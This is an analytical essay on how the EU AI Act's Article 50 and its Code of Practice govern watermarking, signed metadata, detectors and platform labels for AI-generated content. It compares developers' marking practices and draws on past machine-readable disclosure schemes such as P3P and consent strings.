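The Code requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens and exempts "very short text". OpenAI takes this to mean that outputs below 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, need no watermark. That limit is far longer than the single words and captions that the Commission's Guidelines exclude. Article 50(2), as the Commission describes it, covers a fake product review of 120 words, but a signatory that follows OpenAI's reading will leave the review unmarked. Most text messages and social media posts are shorter than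 150 words, and so is the agent's email to the restaurant. The restaurant should at least learn from the notice under Article 50(1) that it is dealing with an agent, but someone reading the review gets no such notice.

Watermarks work poorly on short texts, but a provider that logged its outputs could search them for an exact copy of the 120-word review, and a match that long would rarely be a coincidence. The Code's drafters suggest that logging may suit text, but they make logging and fingerprinting optional and don't accept either as sufficient alone. They cite privacy, security, cost and the difficulty of working at scale, and signatories that do log must give users control over what is kept and for how long. These concerns are reasonable, but they mean that short texts go unmarked both because the technology is limited and because the drafters put privacy ahead of detection.

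Signatories must also make best efforts to preserve existing metadata. If a designer uploads a marked picture and asks for a different hat, the system should keep the picture's metadata where technically feasible. Signatories must forbid users to remove metadata intentionally, although those that release open-source systems need only tell users that leaving it in place is good practice. Signatories may not sell or promote tools for stripping marks. But those that run a social network or search engine are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata there. Meta could therefore delete the metadata from the fan's picture of the footballer when the fan posts it on Facebook, without breaking any binding commitment in this part of the Code.

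### What firms mark

The extra time for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. The table shows what six developers had documented by about then, though Microsoft's entry dates from September and OpenAI's from late November. NVIDIA is the only one of the six that hasn't signed the Code.

| Developer | Content and technique | Models or products covered | Stated gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Text: watermark. Files: signed metadata | 19 Claude models, worldwide | Very short or heavily edited text; six older models with non-default settings |
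| OpenAI | Images: signed metadata and watermark. Audio: watermark. PDFs: signed metadata. Text: watermark | Images and audio from ChatGPT and the API; text from ChatGPT in the EU, and from the API if the customer opts in | Image and video models close to retirement; short, very factual or paraphrased text |
| Google | Images, video, audio and text: watermark. Some images: signed metadata | Gemini app and API, among others | No start dates for individual models |
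| Microsoft | Images, video and audio: metadata, with optional visible watermarks | Microsoft 365 | Visible watermarks are off by default |
| Meta | Images: a detection tool, still a research demo | Meta AI | None stated |
| NVIDIA | SynthID watermark | Cosmos models | None stated |

Practice differs most for text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covers every model on its list. For all of them except the old Claude Opus 3, it also covers text that customers get through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. In August Anthropic promised the watermark for new models at launch and for older ones over the following months. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* said the policy was narrower than reports of a broad transparency milestone suggested. Anthropic has since added many older models to the list. On six older models, the watermark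 may still be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words, which a developer might do for ordinary reasons unrelated to the mark.

Anthropic marks text worldwide because, as it explained in August, it had no durable way to limit the watermark by region. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, so an article that someone in New York writes with ChatGPT will reach a reader in Lisbon unmarked. The Act may not permit this. The European Commission excuses providers outside the EU from responsibility for incidental or unforeseeable use of their outputs in Europe only if their system isn't on the EU market, and ChatGPT is on that market.

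OpenAI also leaves text watermarking off by default for customers of its API, which other firms use to build products on its models. Those firms are often providers themselves, so they have the legal duty to mark the text. A small company that doesn't know about the setting will ship unmarked text.

Google's API customers have had the opposite problem, a mark they can't confirm. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the maker of a small European game asked whether Gemini's text output was watermarked, because Article 50(2) required the game's text to carry a mark. One respondent said that it wasn't and that Google had no plans to change this, but later checked with colleagues and reversed the answer. Other developers asked for documentation they could cite and a tool they could use. A further reply directed them to a general resource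 centre and explained that Google doesn't publish watermarking start dates for each model and has no public tool for checking text from the API. If the correction is right, the game's text has been carrying a mark. The maker may rely on that mark but must be able to show compliance, and a contradictory forum thread is poor evidence of it.

The Code requires two layers of marking for files. OpenAI applies both to images, but for audio it lists only a watermark, although common audio formats can hold metadata. It also leaves out image and video models that it plans to retire soon, though the Act contains no such exception. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, states that not all OpenAI-generated content contains a supported signal.

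Anthropic describes signed metadata for picture files but no watermark. Metadata alone may be acceptable for a chart that Claude draws by running code, since the Commission excludes the results of simple data processing, but it would be harder to defend for an illustration.

Google comes closer to having two layers for images, a watermark and metadata. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, anyone can check images, video and audio for the watermark, and Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* announced C2PA metadata for images from its Nano Banana Pro model. PPC Land reports that Google DeepMind does not watermark near-uniform images or logos in flat colours because the watermark would leave visible flaws. That is a technical limit, and a plain logo is unlikely to deceive anybody about its origin.

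Microsoft always adds information to the metadata of images, video and audio that people generate or alter with AI in Microsoft 365. The "watermarks" in its settings are visible marks, such as a small Copilot icon in the corner of a picture, and are off by default. They would help a deployer label a deepfake, but they don't replace the imperceptible watermark in the Code.

It is harder to tell what Meta marks. Reinisch mentions a research demo that helps people check whether an image came from Meta AI, but doesn't mention marking text. Meta has published open-source watermarking tools for audio, images, video and text, so it can hardly claim to lack the technology, but this doesn't show that its own products use those tools.

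### Who has signed

On 18 November 2026 the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labelling, so 56 had signed both. The signatories for marking include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how much of the world's AI content carries a mark.

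Amazon, Apple, IBM, NVIDIA, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek aren't on the list. Nor are Adobe, the image generator Midjourney and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, whose products make the kind of media that people mistake for real. The European Commission lists Amazon and IBM as signatories of its separate code for general-purpose AI models, so a general dislike of EU codes doesn't explain all of these absences. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of that separate code.

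Firms that haven't signed must still mark their outputs, and some do. NVIDIA applies SynthID to the output of its Cosmos models, according to PPC Land, and Massin names Apple and ElevenLabs as partners in the same scheme. But these firms haven't committed to two layers or to preserving other firms' metadata.

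## Why a valid machine-readable statement can still be false or useless

A mark can be correctly formatted and signed and still contain a false statement. Suppose a fan's AI-generated picture of a footballer reaches a stranger's phone with metadata recording that a camera took it in Lisbon on 3 May. A program can read every field and verify the signature, even though no camera took the picture.

### Four properties

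It helps to separate four things that people tend to mean when they call a machine-readable statement "valid".

| Property | Meaning | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | Software can parse the statement | A format check |
| Authentic | It comes from the claimed signer, and nobody has changed it since | A signature, if the signer has kept the key safe |
| True | What it states is so | Evidence about the event itself |
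| Usable | Somebody can act on it | A trial with the people or programs it is meant for |

A format check tests only whether a statement is correctly formed. It will reject 31 February as a date but accept 3 May, even if the picture was made on another day. A signature shows that somebody with the private key approved exactly this content, but it remains valid even if that person was mistaken or lying.

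The properties don't build on one another in a fixed order. An unsigned note reading "I made this with AI" may well be true, and a false statement can be very usable. False but usable statements probably do the most harm, because software acts on them before any person sees them. Researchers have measured such failures in earlier disclosure schemes.

### P3P: privacy policies written for a browser

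The Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P, was a 2002 web standard for privacy policies that software could read. A site could publish a full policy as a structured file and a compact policy about its cookies. Cookies are small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. The compact policy was a string of short codes, such as IND, which meant the site might keep data indefinitely, and TEL, which meant it might phone people to sell them things.

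By default, Microsoft's Internet Explorer rejected a cookie from a third party, such as an advertiser, if it came with no compact policy or with one that the browser classed as unsatisfactory. Sites therefore had a strong reason to send a compact policy but much less reason to make it accurate.

Leon, Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected compact policies from 33,139 sites for *Token Attempt* (2010). Reading thousands of privacy policies in prose was impractical, so they wrote scripts to find codes that don't exist, required codes that were missing, and codes that conflict, such as a promise to keep nothing identifiable alongside a code for collecting email addresses. They found at least one error on 11,176 sites, or 34%. Of the 100 most-visited sites, 48 had compact policies and 21 of those had errors. Amazon's policy consisted of a single invented code, AMZN, and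 Facebook's in 2009 had been HONK.

Internet Explorer accepted nearly all of these policies. It searched for particular combinations of codes, ignored codes it didn't recognise and never checked whether required ones were missing. By the researchers' count, the default setting would have classed 118 of the 21,963 error-free policies as unsatisfactory, and only 263 of the 11,176 faulty ones. To work around a problem that made the browser treat a site's own pages as a third party's, Microsoft's support site recommended an invalid three-code policy, which the researchers found 2,756 times.

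A better format check would have caught all those errors, but not the string that an article on the O'Reilly technology site recommended for getting cookies past any privacy setting. That string had no errors. It was sent by 4,360 sites and made up about a fifth of all the policies that passed the researchers' tests. The researchers looked for a prose privacy policy on 30 of these sites. They found none on 15, and none of the policies on the other 15 properly matched the codes.

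The check was small and not random, since nearly half the sites came from the domains with the most copies. A mismatch with a prose policy also doesn't prove what a site did with people's data, because the policy may be incomplete or wrong. But the 30 sites included those of Harvard's economics department, a US congressman and a computer shop, and it is hard to believe that all three handled cookies the same way.

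Outside endorsement didn't help much. TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals, had certified 391 sites with compact policies, and 134 of them had errors. The law didn't help much either. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was a representation consumers could rely on, but as of 2010, according to Leon and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission had not acted against any company over a deceptive machine-readable policy.

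### The consent string: a record of a choice nobody made

Unlike P3P codes, which described a site's general practices, the consent string records one visitor's decision. IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, introduced the string in 2018 as part of its Transparency and Consent Framework. When a visitor answers a cookie banner, the firm that runs the banner encodes the answer as a line of characters. The string lists the purposes the visitor accepted, the advertisers who may rely on that acceptance and an identifier for the banner firm. Advertisers' software can then read the string and act on it.

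*Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019) compared visitors' choices with the consent strings that record them under IAB Europe's Transparency and Consent Framework. A crawler visited 22,949 sites, mostly European, and found the framework's banners on 1,426. It loaded each page and read the string without clicking anything. On 141 of those sites (10%), the string already recorded consent, which was false because no one had made a choice.

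The team then refused consent by hand on 508 sites that let users refuse. On 27 of them (5%), the string still recorded consent to all five of the framework's purposes. On another 34, it recorded consent to one to four purposes, but the team didn't count these as violations because the sites might have had another legal basis for those purposes. When two people testing the same site got different results, the team kept the one with fewer violations. The 5% is therefore probably an underestimate for the sites tested.

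Some banner firms also saved the string in a shared cookie, which other firms in the framework could read. On 20 sites, that cookie recorded consent even though the visitor had refused. Another site could then treat the false record as permission to track the same person.

A consent string can also be true at first and become false later. In *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*, Kancherla, Santos and colleagues (2024) accepted cookies and then withdrew consent. The string still recorded consent on 22 (16%) of the 136 sites where they could test it. On 101 sites, third parties that had received the acceptance were not informed of the withdrawal, so their records were out of date even where the site had corrected its own. The 16% here and the 5% in the earlier study don't show a trend, because the earlier study tested refusing consent rather than withdrawing it.

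#### What the courts made of it

The Belgian Data Protection Authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 in 2022 for infringements that included a lack of measures to monitor the validity and integrity of users' recorded choices (*The BE DPA to restore order to the online advertising industry*, 2022). IAB Europe appealed, and the Brussels court put two questions to the European Court of Justice. In March 2024 that court held that the string recording a user's choices is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address, and that a trade body can be jointly responsible for such strings even if it never has direct access to them.

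When the case returned to Brussels, the Court of Appeal of Brussels (2025) rejected IAB Europe's argument that it validated the strings. IAB Europe had instead checked the banner firms' software once, in advance, which stopped the software from producing unreadable or incorrect strings. Nobody checked individual strings afterwards, and the court held that only such a check could prevent advertisers from falsifying consent. IAB Europe's rules did forbid falsification, but the court did not accept that a contract was enough, because the legal duty to take appropriate measures would then have no useful effect.

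IAB Europe had tested whether strings were well-formed, but the court wanted protection against false strings. A provider that tests its marking software before launch but never samples real outputs is in a similar position, although the judgment applies data protection law and does not cover Article 50.

According to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), the court annulled the regulator's decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the infringements and the fine. It did not accept that IAB Europe was also responsible for what happens later in the advertising auction. IAB Europe (2026) reported that in January 2026 the court annulled the regulator's approval of a corrective plan, partly because the plan covered too much. The regulator now had to decide again what IAB Europe must change, although the first complaints dated from 2019.

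### Hospital price files: published but hard to use

American hospitals have had to publish machine-readable price files since January 2021, including the prices they negotiate with each insurer. These files have been disappointing, even if no hospital lied. In November 2024 the US health department's inspector general reported that 37 of 100 sampled hospitals had not met the rules, and estimated the national share at 46%. A month earlier, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the responsible agency had no assurance that the data were complete and accurate enough to use.

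That agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, made a standard template compulsory in July 2024. A template helps software compare files, but it can't supply a number that a hospital doesn't have. Some negotiated prices are percentages or formulas, so from January 2025 hospitals also had to give the average payment they expected in dollars. The agency told hospitals with too little payment history to enter 999999999, then told them to stop in May 2025. The entry was well-formed and followed official instructions, but a program that read it as a real amount would have given a patient a price estimate of just under $1 billion.

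Even an accurate hospital price file may not tell a patient what she will pay for a knee operation, because that depends on her insurance and on which services she turns out to need, and the file contains neither. An employer or a researcher with a database can do more with the same prices. Calling a disclosure "usable" therefore requires saying who can use it, and the same is true of AI marks.

### What validating a C2PA manifest proves

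C2PA is the leading format for signed metadata on AI content. Its basic unit is the manifest, a package of statements about one file. The statements, called assertions, can record which program made the file, whether a generative model was involved and what edits followed. A manifest can also refer to earlier files used to make the current one. Like other signed metadata, it carries a digest and a signature.

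Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, reduce verification to two operations, matching the digest and tracing the certificate. In slightly more detail, a checking program does the following:

1. It parses the manifest. If this fails, there is nothing to check.
2. It recomputes the digest of the picture and compares it with the one in the manifest. A match shows that the manifest belongs to this picture and that nobody has altered the content it covers.
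3. It verifies the signature with the public key in the signer's certificate, a digital document that ties a key to a name.
4. It follows the certificate back to an issuer on a list that the program trusts, and checks that the certificate has not expired or lost its backing.

The parsing step shows that the manifest is well-formed, and the other three show that it is authentic. No step checks a claim such as "a camera took this" against how the picture was made. C2PA's own principles limit validation to checking whether assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with.

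A valid manifest can be false because the signer lied, the signer's software recorded the wrong source, or someone stole the signing key. The most serious threat that Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva model is an insider who compromises a key on a budget below $50,000, though that figure is an assumption, not a measured price. They also argue that a provider cannot demonstrate compliance with Article 50 through self-declared labels without an auditable root of trust. Such a root would make it much easier to find out who signed a false label, but it wouldn't prevent someone from signing one.

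A provider clearly breaches Article 50(2) if its generator signs its pictures as camera photographs, however strong the cryptography, because such a mark doesn't make the output detectable as artificial.

#### Withdrawing trust from a signer

If a signer proves unreliable, the issuer can revoke the signer's certificate so that checking programs stop accepting it. In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III camera could validly sign a picture derived from an image it had not authenticated. Nikon suspended its authentication service for the camera and revoked the certificates it had issued.

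Revoking a certificate because of misleading pictures can also invalidate the signatures on honest photographs that rely on it, since revocation applies to the whole certificate. A timestamp may show that a photograph was signed before the revocation, but that doesn't help much if the fault was there from the start. A program that never checks for revocations will continue to report the old signatures as valid.

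### When the metadata and the watermark disagree

Signatories of the Code must put both signed metadata and a watermark on most files. If a picture loses one mark, the other can still identify it. The two marks can also disagree, because the program that reads the metadata and the one that detects the watermark work independently.

A valid manifest can mislead even if nobody forges anything. Suppose the fan brightens the footballer picture in an ordinary photo editor that discards the old manifest and signs a new one recording only the change in brightness. The new manifest is valid, and its one statement is true. The watermark is still in the pixels, so a stranger who uses the watermark detector learns that an AI system made the picture, but one who checks only the metadata learns just that somebody brightened it. If the editor contains no generative AI, its maker has no marking duty under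 Article 50(2), so the confusing result may not breach the Act.

| Manifest | Watermark | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Records AI generation | Found | The marks agree |
| Records AI generation | Not found | Editing damaged the watermark, the generator never applied one, or the manifest is false |
| Doesn't mention AI | Found | Someone edited an AI picture, an AI tool retouched a photograph, or someone copied the watermark onto a genuine picture |
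| Doesn't mention AI | Not found | A person made the picture, or an AI system made it and left no surviving mark |

The statements that a camera took the retouched photograph and that a model processed it appear to contradict each other, but both are true. The same problem arises when Claude tidies up a human's draft. As Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), a text watermark records a model's involvement, not authorship. A detector that labels such a draft "AI-generated" is therefore making a doubtful claim based on a true signal.

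Combining the two results into one score can make matters worse. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose a rule that gives each check *i* a score *s* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*, and combines them as

1 − ∏(1 − *wᵢsᵢ*).

If a manifest check and a watermark check each have an illustrative weight of 0.6, passing only the manifest check gives a combined score of 0.6, and passing both gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The higher score is sensible if both marks point to the same origin, but the formula has no term for disagreement. A manifest that names a camera as the source and a watermark from an image generator would also score 0.84 together, as long as each passed its own check. A checking program therefore needs to compare what the marks mean before it counts how many passed.

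YouTube labels a video if either sign is present, which avoids the arithmetic but doesn't distinguish an AI video from genuine footage cleaned up with an AI tool. A provider's own detector would probably do better to show both findings and explain them: "This picture carries our watermark. Its metadata doesn't mention AI." Two sentences are harder to automate than a single verdict, but the person checking the picture would know there was something to look into.

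### The case for formats: false statements that can be counted

Researchers could count the failures of P3P and the consent string only because the formats were standard, which is the best argument for keeping machine-readable disclosure instead of relying on prose. Matte and colleagues say the framework's open specification made possible the first systematic comparison of stored and actual choices. Their automatic crawl took about 11 seconds per site. According to Digiday's *Ad trackers continue to collect Europeans’ data without consent under the GDPR*, the shared encoding also helps advertising fraud investigators spot activity that contradicts people's recorded choices.

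The P3P study's scripts checked 33,139 sites for errors in the codes, but the researchers compared codes with prose policies by hand at only 41. That gap would be smaller today because a language model could read thousands of privacy policies quickly, but it couldn't make up for vague policies. Five of the 15 prose policies in the O'Reilly check never mentioned cookies, so neither a person nor a model would have a statement about cookies to compare with the codes.

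The P3P scripts mostly counted malformed or self-contradictory policies. To count false statements, an investigator needs to know the truth from another source. In the consent study, the crawler had clicked nothing, so any recorded consent had to be wrong. Someone testing an image generator can likewise make 1,000 pictures, download them and count how many manifests record AI generation. They can't do the same check on 1,000 pictures from a social network, because they don't know which ones a machine made.

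The method also depends on an open format, which a keyed watermark doesn't have. In September 2026 Nemecek and colleagues found no public tool that could test companies' deployed text watermarks. They could only measure the published version of the watermarking method on other models, which doesn't show how a company has configured its own. A few claims could be checked directly, such as Anthropic's claim that its watermark adds no hidden characters, and the evidence so far was consistent with it. No outside experiment could test others. For example, if a provider secretly gave each customer a different key, it could trace a text to its source by seeing which key matched, and nobody could detect this from the text alone.

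Counting errors doesn't correct them by itself. Researchers had reported technical errors in about a third of full P3P policies in 2003, seven years before the Carnegie Mellon study. Leon and colleagues thought that errors would fall if Internet Explorer began rejecting faulty policies, because sites would have a reason to fix them. But they added that errors harder to detect automatically might increase. A site that had sent HONK could have copied the O'Reilly string instead, replacing a meaningless policy with one that was well-formed but probably false. An authority that only checks whether manifests parse and signatures verify would give AI providers much the same incentive.

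## Who can detect a mark, and when people are informed

Even a well-formed, authentic and true mark informs nobody until someone reads it. Whether the stranger finds out that the footballer picture is AI-generated therefore depends on who has a working detector and what prompts them to use it.

### Why a mark without a detector isn't enough

Article 50(2) requires content to be detectable as well as marked, so marking alone does not satisfy it. The European Commission therefore expects every marking technique a provider uses to have a means of detection that is available to the people who may come across the content. A picture with metadata and a watermark needs a way to read each, although one website can read both.

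If a public industry standard for detection exists, providers must use it, so that anyone can build a detector. Ideally the detector runs on a person's own device. Watermarks don't have such a standard yet, so providers may use their own detector or share one with other firms. Providers may also depend on somebody else's detector, but they remain responsible for it. If a small company builds a picture app on a larger firm's model, and the larger firm closes its detector to the public, the small company is probably in breach, even though every picture from its app still carries a mark.

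### When a hidden mark "informs" someone

Article 50(5) requires people to get the information "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". The lemonade advertisement meets this deadline if its label is visible when the stranger first sees the picture. A hidden mark can't inform the stranger at that moment, so the European Commission, in point 77 of the Guidelines, defines first exposure for hidden marks as the moment when a person is "willing to verify the origin of a specific piece of content" and opens the detection tool.

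The reasoning is that Article 50(5) covers the information "referred to in paragraphs 1 to 4", so it must apply to Article 50(2) in some way. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark outputs and make them detectable, but not to inform anyone, so the only information a person can get from it is the detector's result. Nobody can receive that result until someone runs the detector.

This is coherent, but if the clock starts only when a person asks, the deadline can govern only how promptly and clearly the tool answers. A provider would miss the deadline by e-mailing its results three days after the request, but not by offering a detector that nobody had ever heard of.

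Point 77 is also hard to reconcile with point 143, the Guidelines' general passage on timing. In point 143, the European Commission defines first exposure as any moment when a person is reasonably likely to encounter the output and perceive the disclosure, and it expressly includes content under Article 50(2). One example is coming across a deepfake while scrolling through social media. If that definition governed hidden marks, nearly every provider would miss the deadline, because scrolling doesn't trigger a detector. The words "perceive the disclosure" may avoid this result, since nobody can perceive a hidden mark without a tool. More likely, the drafters wrote point 143 with visible labels in mind.

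A possible intermediate reading would require providers to make the check available when a person first sees the content, for example through a button in the browser or the phone's photo viewer, but not to show the result unasked. The deadline would then have a practical effect, and hidden marks would remain lawful. The Commission's preference for detectors that run on a person's own device is consistent with this reading, as is the Code's encouragement to signatories to offer detection directly inside distribution platforms. But neither document requires this, and a small provider has no control over what browsers and platforms include.

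#### The person who never suspects

The obvious objection to point 77 is that someone who mistakes an AI-generated image for a photograph has no reason to verify it, so the moment of first exposure never comes for that person. IP Stars made this objection to the draft Guidelines by asking readers how often they check content in a detection tool. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency" and gives the example of a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark.

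Google's figures suggest that checking is rare. According to Windows Report's *Google Expands AI Verification Tools Across Gemini, Search, Chrome, and Pixel*, Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than 100 billion images and videos, and people had used the check in the Gemini app more than 50 million times. That is about one check for every 2,000 marked files. The comparison is rough, because many of those files never left their maker's computer and some checks were of unmarked files. But one file can have thousands of viewers, so the share of viewings that lead to a check is probably much smaller.

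People are also more likely to check a picture that looks wrong, such as one showing a hand with six fingers, so they are least likely to open a detector for the most convincing fakes. Better generators will make this worse even if the detectors are perfect.

### What visible labels cover

The Commission's best reply would be that hidden marks were never meant to inform people on their own. Article 50(4) requires deployers to put visible labels on deepfakes and on some text about matters of public interest, and these are the outputs most likely to do harm. The stranger doesn't need a detector for the lemonade advertisement, because the agency must label it.

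Signatories to the European Commission's Code must use an icon or label built around the capital letters "AI" that people can recognise without clicking anything. It normally goes in the content itself, for instance in the top right corner of a picture. In a video, it must appear at the start, after every interruption such as an advertising break, and where possible at regular intervals, so that someone who joins late or sees only a clip has a chance of noticing it. Audio must begin with a short spoken disclaimer.

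So the reply works for honest professionals, but not for the fan, who has no duty to label, and even less for criminals. A fraudster who clones a grandson's voice to ask for money may well count as a deployer and have a legal duty to disclose that the voice is artificial, but won't do it. The generator's hidden mark may be the only disclosure in the recording, and the grandmother won't run the recording through a detector. The labelling duty also leaves out much ordinary deception, such as AI-written product reviews, which don't inform the public on a matter of public interest.

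The exception for private use is narrower than it looks. The European Commission treats any activity that regularly brings a person economic benefit as professional, so a fan who regularly earns money from a page of invented football scenes is a deployer. AI Forensics, a research group, examined search results on TikTok and Instagram and found that accounts specialising in automated AI content had produced over 80% of the content with AI imagery in TikTok's results. If those accounts regularly make money, their owners must label their deepfakes, though the owners may be hard to find.

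### Who can check what today

Under the Code, signatories may offer a detector through a public specification, a downloadable program or an online service. The European Commission's general rule is that the detector must be available to the general public free of charge if the general public may see the content. A signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but authorities, media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations always get unlimited free checks.

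The detector must also tell people whether its result comes from metadata, a watermark or something else, and it must delete submitted content immediately after the check. Anyone can ask for a digitally signed copy of the result with a timestamp and a digest of the content, so a journalist can later prove what the detector reported and when. A signatory that retires a detector must replace it with one that still finds the old marks. A signatory that goes out of business must hand its own detector to the authorities.

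Free-form text is the large exception. Signatories may restrict text detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, because the results are less reliable and could mislead people. The table shows how this affected access to three large providers' detectors in November and early December 2026. A "formal request" in the table is a reasoned request from an authority that needs access for its work, which signatories have promised to grant.

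| Provider | Ordinary person | Journalist | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Metadata in files | The same, plus text after approval | The same, plus text after approval or on formal request |
| OpenAI | Images, audio and PDFs | The same, with higher limits after approval; no published route to the text detector | The same, plus text on formal request |
| Google | Images, video and audio | The same | The same, plus text on formal request |

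Ordinary people have fairly good tools for checking files. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* describes a free checker that reads only the attached credential and leaves the file on the person's device. OpenAI's public page checks for both metadata and watermarks. The SynthID Detector, which Google DeepMind first tested with journalists, also recognises watermarked content from partners including OpenAI and NVIDIA. People can also check through Gemini, Search or Chrome.

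On 12 August 2026, ten days after Article 50 began to apply, the news site Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies. The other seven were not necessarily in breach, because systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

A person also has to know which detector to use. A picture from an unknown generator could carry any firm's watermark, and a negative result from one firm's detector doesn't rule out another firm's watermark. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to reduce this problem. They can adopt a standard way of sending queries to the right detector, put a public signpost in the content that names the detector, build a shared detector, or do something comparable. Until then, someone checking a picture may have to try several websites.

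Many people will probably just ask a chatbot, which can be worse than not checking. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a test in which ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, gave a confident but false answer that a video had no content credentials. The model has changed since, but any general-purpose assistant might still give a confident "no" without a proper check. Even a proper detector's results need careful wording, because people can easily take "no mark found" to mean "genuine". OpenAI warns that its own content can produce a negative result for several reasons, including an audio clip that is too short.

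#### Text, where most people can't check at all

Anthropic's text detector is in private preview. Anthropic says eligible organisations include regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers and researchers, which closely matches the Code's list. Some business customers can also check their own Claude outputs.

The Code promises access to media, fact-checkers and authorities with a legitimate need, but OpenAI's text programme accepts applications only from research, academic and similar institutions that study text provenance. A newspaper that wants to know whether ChatGPT wrote a leaked memo therefore appears to have a good claim to access that OpenAI isn't honouring. The mismatch is smaller for images and audio. The Code promises newsrooms and regulators unlimited checks, while OpenAI lets them apply for higher limits on its checking service but doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI says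 its text policy is consistent with its commitments.

Two arguments support keeping text detectors away from the public. A teacher could accuse an innocent student because of a detector's mistake, and error rates for text are high enough to make this a serious worry. A public detector also helps people who want to remove the mark, because they can keep rewording a passage and testing it until it no longer detects the mark.

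Still, the restriction undermines point 77. A person who never suspects a text doesn't reach first exposure, and under the restriction a person who does suspect it doesn't either, because the last step in the Commission's definition is opening a tool that this person isn't allowed to use. The Guidelines require detection to be available to everyone potentially exposed to the content, without an exception for text. A provider could answer that journalists and fact-checkers check on the public's behalf. That is a reasonable answer for an article that a million people read, but not for a single suspicious e-mail or review, which no fact-checker will look at. The Code lifts the restriction once reliable text detectors become the state of the art, but nobody knows when that will be.

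### What platforms do with the mark

A platform can inform viewers who don't suspect that a picture is AI-generated, because its software can read the mark when somebody uploads the picture and then show a label to everyone who sees it. But a platform that only distributes other people's content isn't a deployer, because it has no authority over the AI system that made the content, so the European Commission can only encourage it to help.

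The Digital Services Act goes somewhat further for the largest platforms. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, and Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on deepfakes among the measures they may take. This provision is broader than Article 50(4) in one respect, because it covers deceptive images whatever technology produced them. But marking is one option on a list, and a platform can argue that other measures are enough.

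Somebody who sees an unlabelled deepfake may also be able to report it to the service hosting it. Covington (2026), a law firm summarising the May draft of the Guidelines, notes that a deepfake without the label Article 50 requires may count as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Hosting services have to process notices about such content. A notice could work against the lemonade agency if it forgot its label, but it wouldn't work against the fan, who had no duty to label anything.

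#### Audits of five to eight platforms

DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* explains that platforms use two kinds of AI label. One is applied when the uploader declares that content is AI-generated, and the other when the platform detects this from metadata or other signals. Journalists have tested the second kind by posting AI content and checking whether the platform labels it.

In autumn 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated content over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. The companies had been promising for two years to help users recognise such content.

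The Washington Post ran a smaller test, reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Its reporters generated one video with OpenAI's Sora, which attached content credentials, and uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, and it put the disclosure in the description, where viewers would have to look for it. One video can't give a reliable disclosure rate for any platform, but it is a clean test of whether each one acts on the metadata.

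AI Forensics counted labels on AI content that other people had posted. About half of the content with AI imagery on TikTok had a label, compared with 23% on Instagram, or three of only 13 posts. These rates aren't directly comparable with Indicator's because they include both uploaders' declarations and automatic labels, and because the researchers had to judge for themselves what was AI-generated.

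Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with three generators and the same number of platforms. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* concluded that the industry was still falling short of a basic requirement. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news media standards body IPTC, explains one of the gaps. Meta AI was using an IPTC metadata field to record that a picture was AI-generated, while OpenAI and Google put the same kind of statement in C2PA metadata. Instagram recognised some of the Meta AI pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they weren't reading the IPTC field. The disclosure failed on those platforms even though nobody had stripped or forged the metadata.

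The audits measure labels, which isn't quite the same as measuring whether marks survive. A platform may read the metadata, show a label and then delete the metadata, so viewers are informed but a journalist who downloads the file finds no mark. Or it may keep the metadata but show no label, so the journalist can find the mark but ordinary viewers aren't told. Sometimes the mark is lost before the file reaches any platform. The Decoder's reporter found that right-clicking on a Sora video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without credentials.

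All these tests came before August 2026, and some results are probably out of date. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, reports that YouTube had begun labelling automatically by then. But the AI Act has not given the other platforms a new duty to do the same, so there is little legal reason to expect them to improve sharply.

### Whether people notice and understand labels

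Even if the platform labels the fan's picture, the stranger still has to see the label and interpret it correctly. In its March 2026 audit, Indicator described ordinary users struggling to interpret AI labels, and people dismissing real images as synthetic.

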